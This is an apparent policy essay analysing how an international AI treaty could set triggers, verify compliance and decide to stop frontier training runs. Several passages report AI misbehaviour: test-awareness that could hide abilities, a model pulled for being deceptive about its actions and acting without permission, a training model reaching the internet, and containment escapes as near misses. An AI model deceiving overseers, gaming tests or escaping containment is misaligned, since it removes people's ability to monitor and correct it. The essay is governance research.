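| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any run above 10^22 FLOP but below the bans | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations. The same chips would therefore need about two years to reach 10^24, so a hobbyist is unlikely to break the ban by accident.

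The lower limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. An authority could not take back the downloaded copies, but it could try to stop people from making them much more capable.

The Llama-sized model in the example would use more than six times the compute that MIRI's ban allows, but less than the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. People have used Llama 3 since 2024 without a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. They compare the limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

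A compute threshold can stop a harmless project, such as a very large model that only forecasts the weather, but MIRI's technical body could exempt it. The threshold can also miss dangerous models, which is harder to fix. A developer with better data or methods could build one below the limit, or could improve a finished model's results without more training by letting it work longer on each answer. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

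### How a fixed threshold ages

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^24 / r^t FLOP after t years.

| | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| After 1 year | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| After 2 years | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| After 3 years | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

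If a treaty kept its ban at 10^24 FLOP for two years, developers could legally build models as capable as those that need 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. At the sixfold rate, the figure would be 3.6 × 10^25.

The threefold rate that MIRI uses comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At those rates, the compute needed falls between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year, so the sixfold rate is slightly faster than the paper's range. The paper's data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, so they can't show how fast the compute requirement is falling now that developers also get large gains from reinforcement learning.

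Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A single advance like this could leave a threshold badly out of date if a committee reviewed it only once a year.

This is why MIRI's agreement would restrict research too. The limits would cover better training methods, ways to spread a training run across many unmonitored sites, better AI chip manufacturing, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned work, but scientists could still develop AI for a particular use, such as diagnosing disease.

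Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without restrictions an ordinary home computer would eventually be enough to build a dangerous model. If the threefold rate continues, they are right that a limit on compute can't keep working for decades unless research is limited too. But a ban on publishing would probably face a challenge under the US Constitution's protection of free speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on it.

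### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold deals with the danger more directly. Testers choose a harmful ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and write tasks that require it. One task might be to get into a simulated company network. The testers give the model tools and several attempts, then compare its results with a level fixed in advance. Good testers also try to bring out the model's full ability, for example by switching off the safeguards that make it refuse.

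METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies under which companies test their models during training, before deployment and after deployment. An authority could therefore learn of a dangerous ability before a training run ended, though not before it began.

OpenAI's rules have two such thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had determined on 7 August that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level. It applied its strictest security to work on Astra, and much of that work was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. Under its rules, a model can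 cross the highest threshold and still go on sale with enough safeguards. A treaty would have to state whether crossing a threshold meant a halt or only stricter conditions.

Tests can miss a danger because they differ from real use. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its staff had seen a new long-running model fail in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. These improved the next round of testing, but each was written only after someone had encountered the failure.

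A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it then behaves better or hides an ability, the results will be too reassuring. Anthropic's 2025 system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 recorded that the model said it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated checks. OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set a level at which work must stop, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would help, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

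Tests can also exaggerate a danger. A simulated network may have no security staff to notice an intruder, and a model that does well on questions about viruses may be little help to an amateur in a real laboratory.

Despite these limits, testing has already kept one model off the market. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal. These are faults of behaviour, so a treaty that measured only ability could have allowed the release.

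OpenAI wants developers to agree on shared thresholds. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its policy chief, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national rules based on capability. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, and a lower score is better. For example, a model that always gives the correct token a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10.

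Developers can calculate perplexity throughout a training run, so an authority could see a model approaching the limit, but perplexity is a poor trigger on its own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The scores OpenAI has published come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. InfoCom adds that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

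For the first threshold, OpenAI proposes that developers show they can still monitor the model reliably, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. This condition is sensible because a developer that can't tell what its model is doing has little basis for calling it safe.

### Waiting for something to go wrong

An incident can be stronger evidence than a test, because the system has done something dangerous outside a simulation. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a badly configured part of the network. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

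The treaty would have to define a serious incident. Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if it causes a death, breaches laws that protect fundamental rights, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or seriously harms health, property or the environment. The September escape would probably not qualify, although OpenAI thought it serious enough to stop work. A useful definition would also include near misses, such as a model getting past its containment or copying itself without permission.

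OpenAI's rules show how a near miss could trigger a short halt. When the monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it alerts the staff. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. An authority could require the same of every frontier developer, and ask for more evidence before ordering a longer stop.

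A rule that triggers stop orders after incidents can stop the wrong project. If an engineer connects a test computer to the internet by mistake, the accident may have more to do with the engineer than with the model, and halting other laboratories would achieve little. Developers would also have a reason to hide accidents if any report could lead to a stop order. Aviation reduces this problem by letting pilots report many near misses without punishment, but an AI authority could hardly promise never to act on what it learned.

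The more serious weakness of waiting for an incident before ordering a stop is that the first one might be too severe to recover from. Developers can already slow down without an incident. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose auditors examine 100 training runs. They find that 5 are dangerous and 60 are safe, but can't decide about the other 35. A rule of "stop if shown dangerous" would let 95 runs go ahead, while "proceed only if shown safe" would allow only 60. With tests as unreliable as today's, the undecided group could be large, so the burden of proof might matter more than the exact thresholds.

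The European Commission mostly follows "stop if shown dangerous", since it needs a serious and substantiated concern before it can take a model off the market. MIRI's agreement leans heavily towards stopping projects unless they are shown to be safe. Its members would assume that any unauthorised training above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, and they would have to switch off AI computers whenever inspectors couldn't verify their use.

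The best argument for making developers prove safety is that they hold the evidence. If an authority could stop a project only after showing it was dangerous, the authority would have to build its case from records the developer controls, and the developer could keep training in the meantime. A developer that had to prove safety would have to hand over the evidence before continuing.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers already use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. In a safety case for an AI model, the developer might argue that the model can't do serious harm, or that it can but the developer's controls would prevent it, with test results to support each step.

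OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be hard. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The September guidelines did not cover deployment, but by November OpenAI required a safety review before its staff could use a model outside research, and another before release to customers (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the stages).

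This is a large step towards "proceed only if shown safe", and it comes from a company that loses money by waiting. But OpenAI's managers review OpenAI's own evidence, overseen by a committee of the foundation that controls the company. An international authority would need independent reviewers with enough expertise to find a mistake in a safety case. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases, expects that one could run to hundreds of pages.

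A strict burden of proof could also stop almost every project. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible, and that a good safety case would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. If developers still can't set that limit for their strongest models, an honest reviewer would have to reject every safety case for them.

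A careless reviewer could make the opposite mistake and accept a flawed safety case. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that such an old aircraft must be safe.

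A treaty could vary the burden of proof by project. Under Miotti's draft, developers of systems above 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they followed the required safeguards, while work below that level would be exempt from the treaty's rules unless it involved highly dangerous AI. A compute threshold is probably best used this way, to select the projects that need a safety case. Tests can then supply much of the evidence. The authority could reopen an approved case after an incident.

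### Changing the triggers without a new treaty

The numbers and descriptions of dangerous abilities that negotiators choose will go out of date. OpenAI is already rewriting its own thresholds, many of which date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The treaty therefore needs a way to change its triggers without being ratified again.

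Under Miotti's proposal, members would review the compute limits at least once a year until an agency took over. Under MIRI's, the director-general could use the 30-day emergency power to change both the compute limits and the boundaries of restricted research. The EU's method falls between these two. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within three months, or six if they extend the deadline.

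The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets its members update the lists of chemicals without amending the treaty. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no country objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a country objects, the full membership decides. Members added the Novichok nerve agents after an attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, but the change did not take effect until June 2020. At the threefold yearly rate, the compute needed for a given AI ability would have fallen about twelvefold in those 27 months.

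Negotiators could avoid this delay by writing a schedule into the treaty, for example by dividing the compute limit by three every year unless the members vote otherwise. A ban that started at 10^24 FLOP would then reach 10^22, a week's work for 16 H100 chips, after a little over four years. The schedule would ban harmless projects if research slowed down, or allow dangerous ones if it sped up.

A schedule would also have a legal advantage in the United States. The Senate would approve the formula together with the treaty, so lowering the limit would not depend on a later decision by an international body, the kind of decision the court refused to enforce in *NRDC v. EPA*. Capability tests can't follow a schedule because nobody knows in advance which new dangers they will have to cover, so updates to them would still have to go through an American agency.

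## How an authority would find out about a dangerous project

Even with a well-chosen trigger, the authority can't stop a training run it doesn't know about. An honest developer would report the run, but a dishonest one, perhaps with its government's help, could lie about what its computers were doing or hide the computers.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the authority's job into four checks: whether the developer has described its work truthfully, whether that work follows the rules, whether known data centres are being used for anything else, and whether there are data centres that nobody has reported. Anyone trying to cheat has to get past only one check and will choose the weakest, so an authority with three excellent checks and one poor one would still miss most cheating.

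| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production records | How many new chips exist and who bought them | What the chips compute | Manufacturers keep their own, but there is no international register |
| Registers of data centres | Where the large known computers are | Hidden sites | Only in part, in some countries |
| Declarations | What a developer admits to doing | Whether it is lying | Some developers report to national regulators |
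| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | What they computed before the visit | The method is ready, but no AI treaty provides for it |
| Checks on computing | Whether known chips did the declared work | Work on hidden chips | Mostly as research and small trials |
| National intelligence | Signs of a secret project | Proof that a government is willing to publish | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | What people inside a project know | A project with a few loyal staff | Some national laws protect them |

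### Finding the chips

Most plans start with tracking chips because chips are physical, expensive and hard to replace. Electricity use alone would not reveal a training run because electricity has too many other uses.

A few factories make nearly all the world's advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory to the scrapyard and checking that each is where its owner says it is.

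Chips already in use are much harder to find. Under MIRI's proposed agreement between the United States and China, police and intelligence agencies would search for them using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, tip-offs and challenge inspections. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because each government would assume the other had held chips back. They also think tracking only new chips would be a mistake, because there could still be enough unmonitored older chips for a secret project even if new ones soon make up most of the world's computing power.

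MIRI's limit of 16 chips would cover many universities and small companies. Baker and colleagues aim only at projects that use thousands of chips for months, and say that monitoring may be practical only for much larger ones. Their plan would be far easier to run and would leave most researchers alone, but it couldn't enforce MIRI's limits. Neither plan deals fully with ordinary computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves out consumer graphics cards, although the best ones are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

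An authority could build a register of data centres from owners' reports and check it against satellite images, which can show the power and cooling equipment that a large site needs. The EU already requires operators of larger data centres to report their energy use to a European database, but they don't have to report what they compute. Satellite images can't show that either, and a government could disguise a site.

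### How long a secret training run would take

The time a training run takes depends on the number of chips and the speed of each one. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A site with 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's ban begins, in:

10^24 / (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

A smaller site is easier to hide, but it has to stay hidden for longer. With 100 chips, the run would take about 290 days. If inspectors visited each site every 90 days and could see only what was running at the time, they would have about a one in three chance of arriving during a 29-day run, but would arrive at least three times during a 290-day run.

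MIRI assumes faster chips, 16 of which can perform 10^22 operations in a week. At that speed, 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 in about 11 days, and the chance of a visit during the run would fall to about one in eight. Occasional visits are therefore not enough unless inspectors can also find out what the chips did between visits.

### Looking inside a data centre

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable". Inspectors can count chips, compare them with factory records and look for rooms missing from the building plans, much as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. Cameras can show whether anyone moves the chips afterwards. But inspections take a lot of work, and inspectors can't watch a site all the time. The strictest kind of audit, which combines surprise visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring, is not yet feasible.

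An inspector can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. The developer would have to declare how it was using the chips, and the authority could check the declaration in several ways.

The chips could also record their own work. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could keep a signed log of what the chip does. This would give the most detailed evidence, but hardware security has often failed. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security component in 2020. Fixing a hardware flaw could also require replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

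Separate devices could instead record the data that passes between computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, and any change to the data would almost certainly change the code. The developer would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. The method can't find data centres that the authority doesn't know about.

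Sensors could also measure how much power the chips use. If a company said its chips had spent the month answering customers, but they had used far more power than that work needed, inspectors would ask why. To check a declared training run, inspectors could rerun random parts of it on computers they trusted and compare the results.

These measurements are imprecise, which is a serious problem at large sites. Sensors that measured the work of 100,000 chips to within 1% could miss the work of 1,000 chips, enough to reach MIRI's limit in 29 days. A system like this could catch a company that secretly trained a model several times larger than it declared, but it could miss a run just over the limit.

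### People who know

A large project is hard to keep secret because many people work on it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, whatever the others do. With 287 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 - 0.99^287, or about 94%. With 20 people, it is only 18%.

A government that wanted to cheat would involve only a few people it trusted. AI is making this easier by taking over more of the research. Some people would still have to build and maintain the data centre, but they might not know what it was for.

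Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. MIRI also proposes interviewing AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to ban, so inspectors could plausibly keep track of many of them.

Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to American officials. People who report to an international authority would need similar protection. A company engineer might trust that protection, but someone in a military laboratory could go to prison for speaking to foreign inspectors.

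Intelligence agencies can look for secret projects without anyone's permission. The IAEA often relied on their information, as it did in North Korea. Under a treaty between the United States and China, smaller countries could expect each power to watch the other closely, but they would have little protection if both decided to ignore a violation. Governments may also refuse to reveal their sources, or be wrong, as the United States was about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. An authority therefore has good reason to check such reports itself.

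### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues reviewed existing research, interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways to defeat each verification method. They concluded that states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: features built into chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors combined with reruns of computations. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could begin with little preparation. A determined government could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

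Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, asked which agreements states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
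| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

An authority with the power to stop training runs would need the third kind of agreement. The forecast of success within five years is encouraging because Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions: developers could spread training across many small sites, training methods might improve quickly, and a treaty might have to cover secret military work.

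Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence could each, if fully developed, verify compliance alone, though they admit that nobody knows how reliable these would be. Harack and colleagues would use them only to support technical checks. Relying mainly on technical checks is safer when a government is hiding the project, because the government can choose and watch the staff. Whistleblowers are more promising when a company is deceiving its own government.

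Both teams expect features built into chips to be difficult. Harack and colleagues think new built-in features would take years to design and spread, while separate devices might be ready after several months of focused work. MIRI's plan could begin before either is ready, because inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips from the start. That would be quicker but much more intrusive.

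These studies are not fully independent. Miles Brundage worked on both 2025 reports, and MIRI's Aaron Scher contributed to the one by Harack and colleagues. The studies also mostly cover what engineers could do if governments let them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI survey, assumes strong political support, and *How to Catch a GPU* does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

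The five years of serious effort had not begun when the reports appeared. Research on secure devices for monitoring chips, one of the main lines of work, received $4.1 million in 2024 (Baker et al.), enough to buy about 137 H100 chips.

### How many inspections are enough

If one inspection finds a violation with probability d, then k independent inspections find it with probability:

1 - (1 - d)^k

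If each inspection has a 30% chance of finding a violation, five inspections would find it about 83% of the time. This assumes that the inspections are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose half of all violations are at sites missing from the register, which inspectors never visit, and each inspection has a 60% chance of finding a violation at the other sites. The average chance for one inspection is still 30%, but five inspections would find the violation only about 49% of the time.

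| Inspections | Chance of detection if independent | Chance if half the violations are at unknown sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

Adding a different kind of evidence is usually better than adding more inspections. Inspectors with the same training and instruments may make the same mistakes, and a government that passes one inspection learns what inspectors look for. Inspectors will never visit a site they don't know about, but an electrician who worked there might report it.

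More inspections also produce more false alarms. If each inspection has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, ten independent inspections of an innocent laboratory have an 18% chance of producing at least one false report. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in steps, first asking for an explanation, then carrying out a focused investigation, then tightening monitoring and, if necessary, imposing a temporary pause.

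### Inspection and secrecy

A developer has good reasons to keep inspectors out. Its training methods are trade secrets, and a competitor that copied the model's weights (its trained parameters) would have the model without paying to train it. Governments also run AI on military secrets, which they would be reluctant to show to a rival's inspectors even if they were keeping the agreement.

Software could do part of the inspection in place of human inspectors. With confidential computing, a chip runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the result. The developer can check beforehand that the program won't copy its model, and the inspectors can check that the right program ran. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that people can check every byte of a program to make sure it keeps nothing, which they can't do with a human inspector's memory.

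OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated the method with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Harack thinks regulators could already use it at scale for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because the companies that designed it were not trying to keep out the United States or China.

For more sensitive work, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. While running, the developer's computers would produce fingerprints of the data without revealing it. The developer would later send the encrypted data to the neutral centre, which would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints, run the authority's tests and release only the results.

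The authority's tests would stay secret too. A test for biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But nobody has shown how to build a data centre secure enough to satisfy both governments. A "fail" without an explanation would also be hard to act on, because the accused government would demand the reasons, and these might reveal the secrets the system was supposed to protect.

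### Could governments leave it too late?

All these methods work best while AI chips are expensive and most of them are in a few large data centres. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Peter Barnett, a MIRI researcher, co-wrote the proposed agreement between the United States and China, and his paper examines what could make such a system impossible.

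Barnett lists 15 such developments in four groups. Chips could spread too widely to track. Better methods could let developers train dangerous models on small or scattered computers. Somebody could train or release such a model. Politics could also get in the way, for example if voters came to depend on AI or states refused inspections. A state that refuses inspections can later allow them, but Barnett rates five of the 15 developments as almost impossible to reverse: better training methods and entirely new approaches to AI, which governments can't make researchers forget, and the creation, release or independent spread of a dangerous model.

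Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards, so an authority would then have to watch small computers as well as large ones. Even if the model were deleted, nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain. For these reasons, Barnett, like his MIRI colleagues, wants governments to prepare before there is clear evidence of danger.

Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, paying for better monitoring and making developers report what their models can do. Small buyers would mostly rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. The United States and China would start exchanging information. None of this would halt AI development now, and he considers the costs relatively small.

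How long governments have to act depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites both the threefold yearly fall in required compute that MIRI's agreement assumes and estimates as high as sixtyfold. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, 16 chips could train an equally capable one in the same time after about eight years at the slower rate, or just over two at the faster rate. Barnett is right that time is running out unless something interrupts the trend, but governments could have enough time for long negotiations or hardly any.

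Barnett also assumes that a restraint has to stop every catastrophically dangerous model, though he accepts that his measures matter less to governments willing to live with more risk. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that any limit can hold forever. They see verification as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. On that view, a system that delayed most developers by a few years would still be useful.

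An authority may also have less opportunity to act than Barnett suggests. His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that could substantially help build a more dangerous successor, or that someone could modify to do so. Some people would say such models already exist. OpenAI's Astra, which the company classified as Critical in cybersecurity, might qualify on other grounds. If any existing model meets the definition, an authority would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

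Barnett's claim that costs would be low is only partly convincing. Reporting chip sales would be cheap, but if universities and smaller countries could not easily buy chips, they would depend on a few large cloud companies, most of them American. Barnett also wants new chips to work only if their location can be verified. Whoever controlled that system might be able to switch off another country's computers.

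Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to monitor each other's nuclear sites, as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. But both countries kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating would not have changed the balance between them. Under Barnett's assumptions, one hidden AI project could cause a catastrophe, so each side would have to trust the inspectors far more. Keeping chip records is the easiest of his recommendations to defend, because governments already need the records to enforce export controls, and reconstructing them will be much harder after the chips have changed hands.

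## Who would decide to stop a project, and how fast

An inspector's report stops a project only if somebody judges the evidence and signs an order, and somebody else obeys it, before the project does harm. But if orders are too easy to issue, the authority will halt harmless projects and governments will lose patience with it.

### Four possible decision-makers

A technical director could act fastest, because one person doesn't need to hold a vote. The World Health Organization already lets its director-general declare an international emergency without the agreement of his advisers. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did this for mpox in July 2022, although nine of his 15 advisers were against it. But his declaration led only to advice, which governments could ignore. They would be much warier of a director who could halt a project worth billions of dollars, and would want to be able to dismiss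 that director.

That would make the director less independent. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the first head of the OPCW, who was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

A council of states would carry more political weight, because governments would find it awkward to ignore an order they had voted for. But alliances would also influence their votes. A vote of all member states would have the broadest support but take the longest to arrange. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would require the full membership to meet only once a year, which is too infrequent for judging a training run, though it could also hold special sessions.

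A court would be the most independent, and judges can act quickly when they have to. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. The next day the court ordered the United States to do all it could to prevent the execution, but Arizona carried it out within hours. The final judgment took more than two years. A court could therefore respond quickly in an emergency, but it would need technical advisers to understand an AI model.

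The conditional treaty would give the decision to a network of AI safety institutes. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, an article that supports the treaty, argues that somebody has to decide how close to losing control is too close, and that public institutes are independent of the mostly private developers. The institutes are independent of developers, but they belong to governments, so they are less independent when a government wants the model.

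### What each voting rule makes easy or hard

Suppose the authority has a 15-member council, and every member votes on whether to stop a project.

| Rule | What a stop order needs | Smallest group that can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 15 votes | 1 |
| Two-thirds majority | 10 votes | 6 |
| Simple majority | 8 votes | 8 |
| Majority, with a veto for five members | 8 votes, and none of the five against | 1 of the five |
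| Reverse three-quarters | No votes; it stands unless 12 vote to cancel it | 12 |
| Reverse consensus | No votes; it stands unless all 15 vote to cancel it | 15 |

A unanimity rule makes it easy for governments to join, because each can veto an order against its own laboratories, but those vetoes also make a stop order very unlikely. Such rules are common where security is at stake, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note that drew partly on conversations with language models. Organisations that could vote often avoid doing so. Gould's *What Consensus?* (2016) coded the rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in decisions by consensus. Deciding by consensus may keep members friendly, but Forethought cites a survey in which people working at international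 organisations associated consensus rules with worse problem-solving.

A simple majority makes decisions easier, but governments that expect to lose votes may refuse to join. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that organisations with majority or weighted voting were more likely to have exit clauses, which they see as insurance for weaker states. An exit clause need not undermine a stop order if it requires enough notice. Article XV of Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would require a year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, roughly the time it took to build the fastest frontier data centre so far. Either period is longer than a three-month training run, so a government couldn't legally escape an order by leaving.

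The authority could weight its members' votes, as the International Monetary Fund does, mostly by the size of each economy. The IMF's biggest decisions need 85% of the votes, which gives the United States an effective veto. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) argues that an organisation's formal decisions can't stray far from its members' real power, because large states would take part less or undo the decisions behind the scenes. This is a strong argument for weighting votes on trade or loans. In an AI authority, though, votes weighted by computing power would give the United States and China the most say over whether to stop their own laboratories. An outright veto for leading AI states, like the one in the Security Council, would make this problem worse, because each of them could block any decision to stop its own projects.

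In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) consider all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, because it is hard to allow efficient decisions while protecting members' legitimate interests. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a cost that rises with the square of the number bought. One vote might cost 1 unit and ten votes 100, so a government would buy many votes only on the questions that mattered most to it. They accept that the idea may be too new to adopt soon. In a vote on a stop order, the government that cared most would often be the one whose laboratory faced the order, and it could buy many votes against it.

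Under a reverse rule, a decision stands unless enough members vote to cancel it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses this rule for trade disputes. Before the WTO began work in 1995, a government that lost a dispute could stop the other members from adopting the ruling. Now members adopt a panel's report unless one side appeals or every member present agrees to reject it, so even the winner would have to agree to a rejection. Appeals turned out to be the weak point. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and from December 2019 there were too few to hear a case. A losing government could then hold up a ruling by filing an appeal.

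A reverse rule also depends on an official willing to act first. When the European Commission proposes to fine a country that uses the euro for an excessive deficit, the fine stands unless a large majority of governments rejects it within ten days. In 2016, when Spain and Portugal were both due for a fine, the Commission proposed setting the fines at zero.

The best compromise for a stop order is probably a reverse rule for the first days and an ordinary majority after that. According to Forethought, important decisions at Intelsat, the satellite organisation, once needed America's votes plus another 12.5%, but after 60 days another 8.5% was enough. An AI authority could do the opposite and make a stop harder to continue the longer it lasted.

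### The rules in the treaty drafts

The draft on If Anyone Builds It came before Scher and colleagues' agreement, and the two give the decision to different governments.

| Step | Draft on If Anyone Builds It | Agreement by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a mid-sized run | Art. IV: 30 days without a reply counts as approval, but the agency can take longer | Art. IV(2)(b): American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
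| Pause a run | Art. IV: the agency | Art. IV(2)(e): the technical body; Art. III(3)(c): either country can veto |
| Change limits in an emergency | Art. III: the director-general, for 30 days; then a council majority | Art. III(4)(d): the director-general, for 30 days; then both countries |
| Order a challenge inspection | Art. X: a council majority; access within 24 hours | Art. X(3): both countries; access within 24 hours |
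| Answer a complaint | Art. XI: reply within 36 hours, explain within 5 days | Art. XI(1)(a): the same |
| Find a violation | Arts. III and XI: a council majority | Arts. III(3)(c) and XI(3): both countries |

The earlier draft has a 15-member council made up of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected members. Each has one vote and none has a veto, so the council could outvote the United States. If members couldn't agree on an emergency change within 24 hours, a majority of those voting would decide. A meeting needs only ten members, so six governments could approve the change. The later agreement makes it more plausible that the United States and China would join, but less plausible that the authority would issue an order against a laboratory in either country.

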